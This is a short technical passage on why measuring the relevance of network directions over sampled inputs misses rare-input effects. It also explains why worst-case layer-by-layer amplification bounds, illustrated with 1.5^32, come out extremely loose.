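Defining a direction's relevance by its effect on the output solves the super weight problem, but the effect has to be measured on some set of inputs. Fisher information is usually an average over such inputs. Suppose a small change along one direction shifts the output by 0.001 on every input, while a change along another shifts it by 1 on one input in a million and has no effect on the rest. The mean squared shift is one millionth in both cases, so the two directions rank equally. A test on 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly show no effect for the second direction.

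More tests help only with inputs that resemble the tested ones. A direction that is irrelevant for English prose might be essential for a rare programming language, or for a phrase that triggers unusual behavior. Greenspan and colleagues list the failure of statistical assumptions under new inputs among the problems they want to solve. They also mention that some descriptions of a network's internal features fail after slight changes to the inputs, but they do not yet have a method that avoids this. If researchers measure relevance on a sample, the resulting bound applies only to the distribution the sample came from, unless they can also prove something about all other inputs.

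Such proofs are possible in principle, but the bounds tend to be very loose. One method is to bound how much each layer can amplify a change, then multiply the bounds together. If each of 32 layers can amplify a change by at most 1.5, the whole network can amplify it by at most 1.5³², or about 430,000. This bound holds for every input. But to guarantee that the output changes by no more than 0.01, changes at the first layer would have to stay below about 0.00000002, even if the actual amplification on ordinary text is close to 1.
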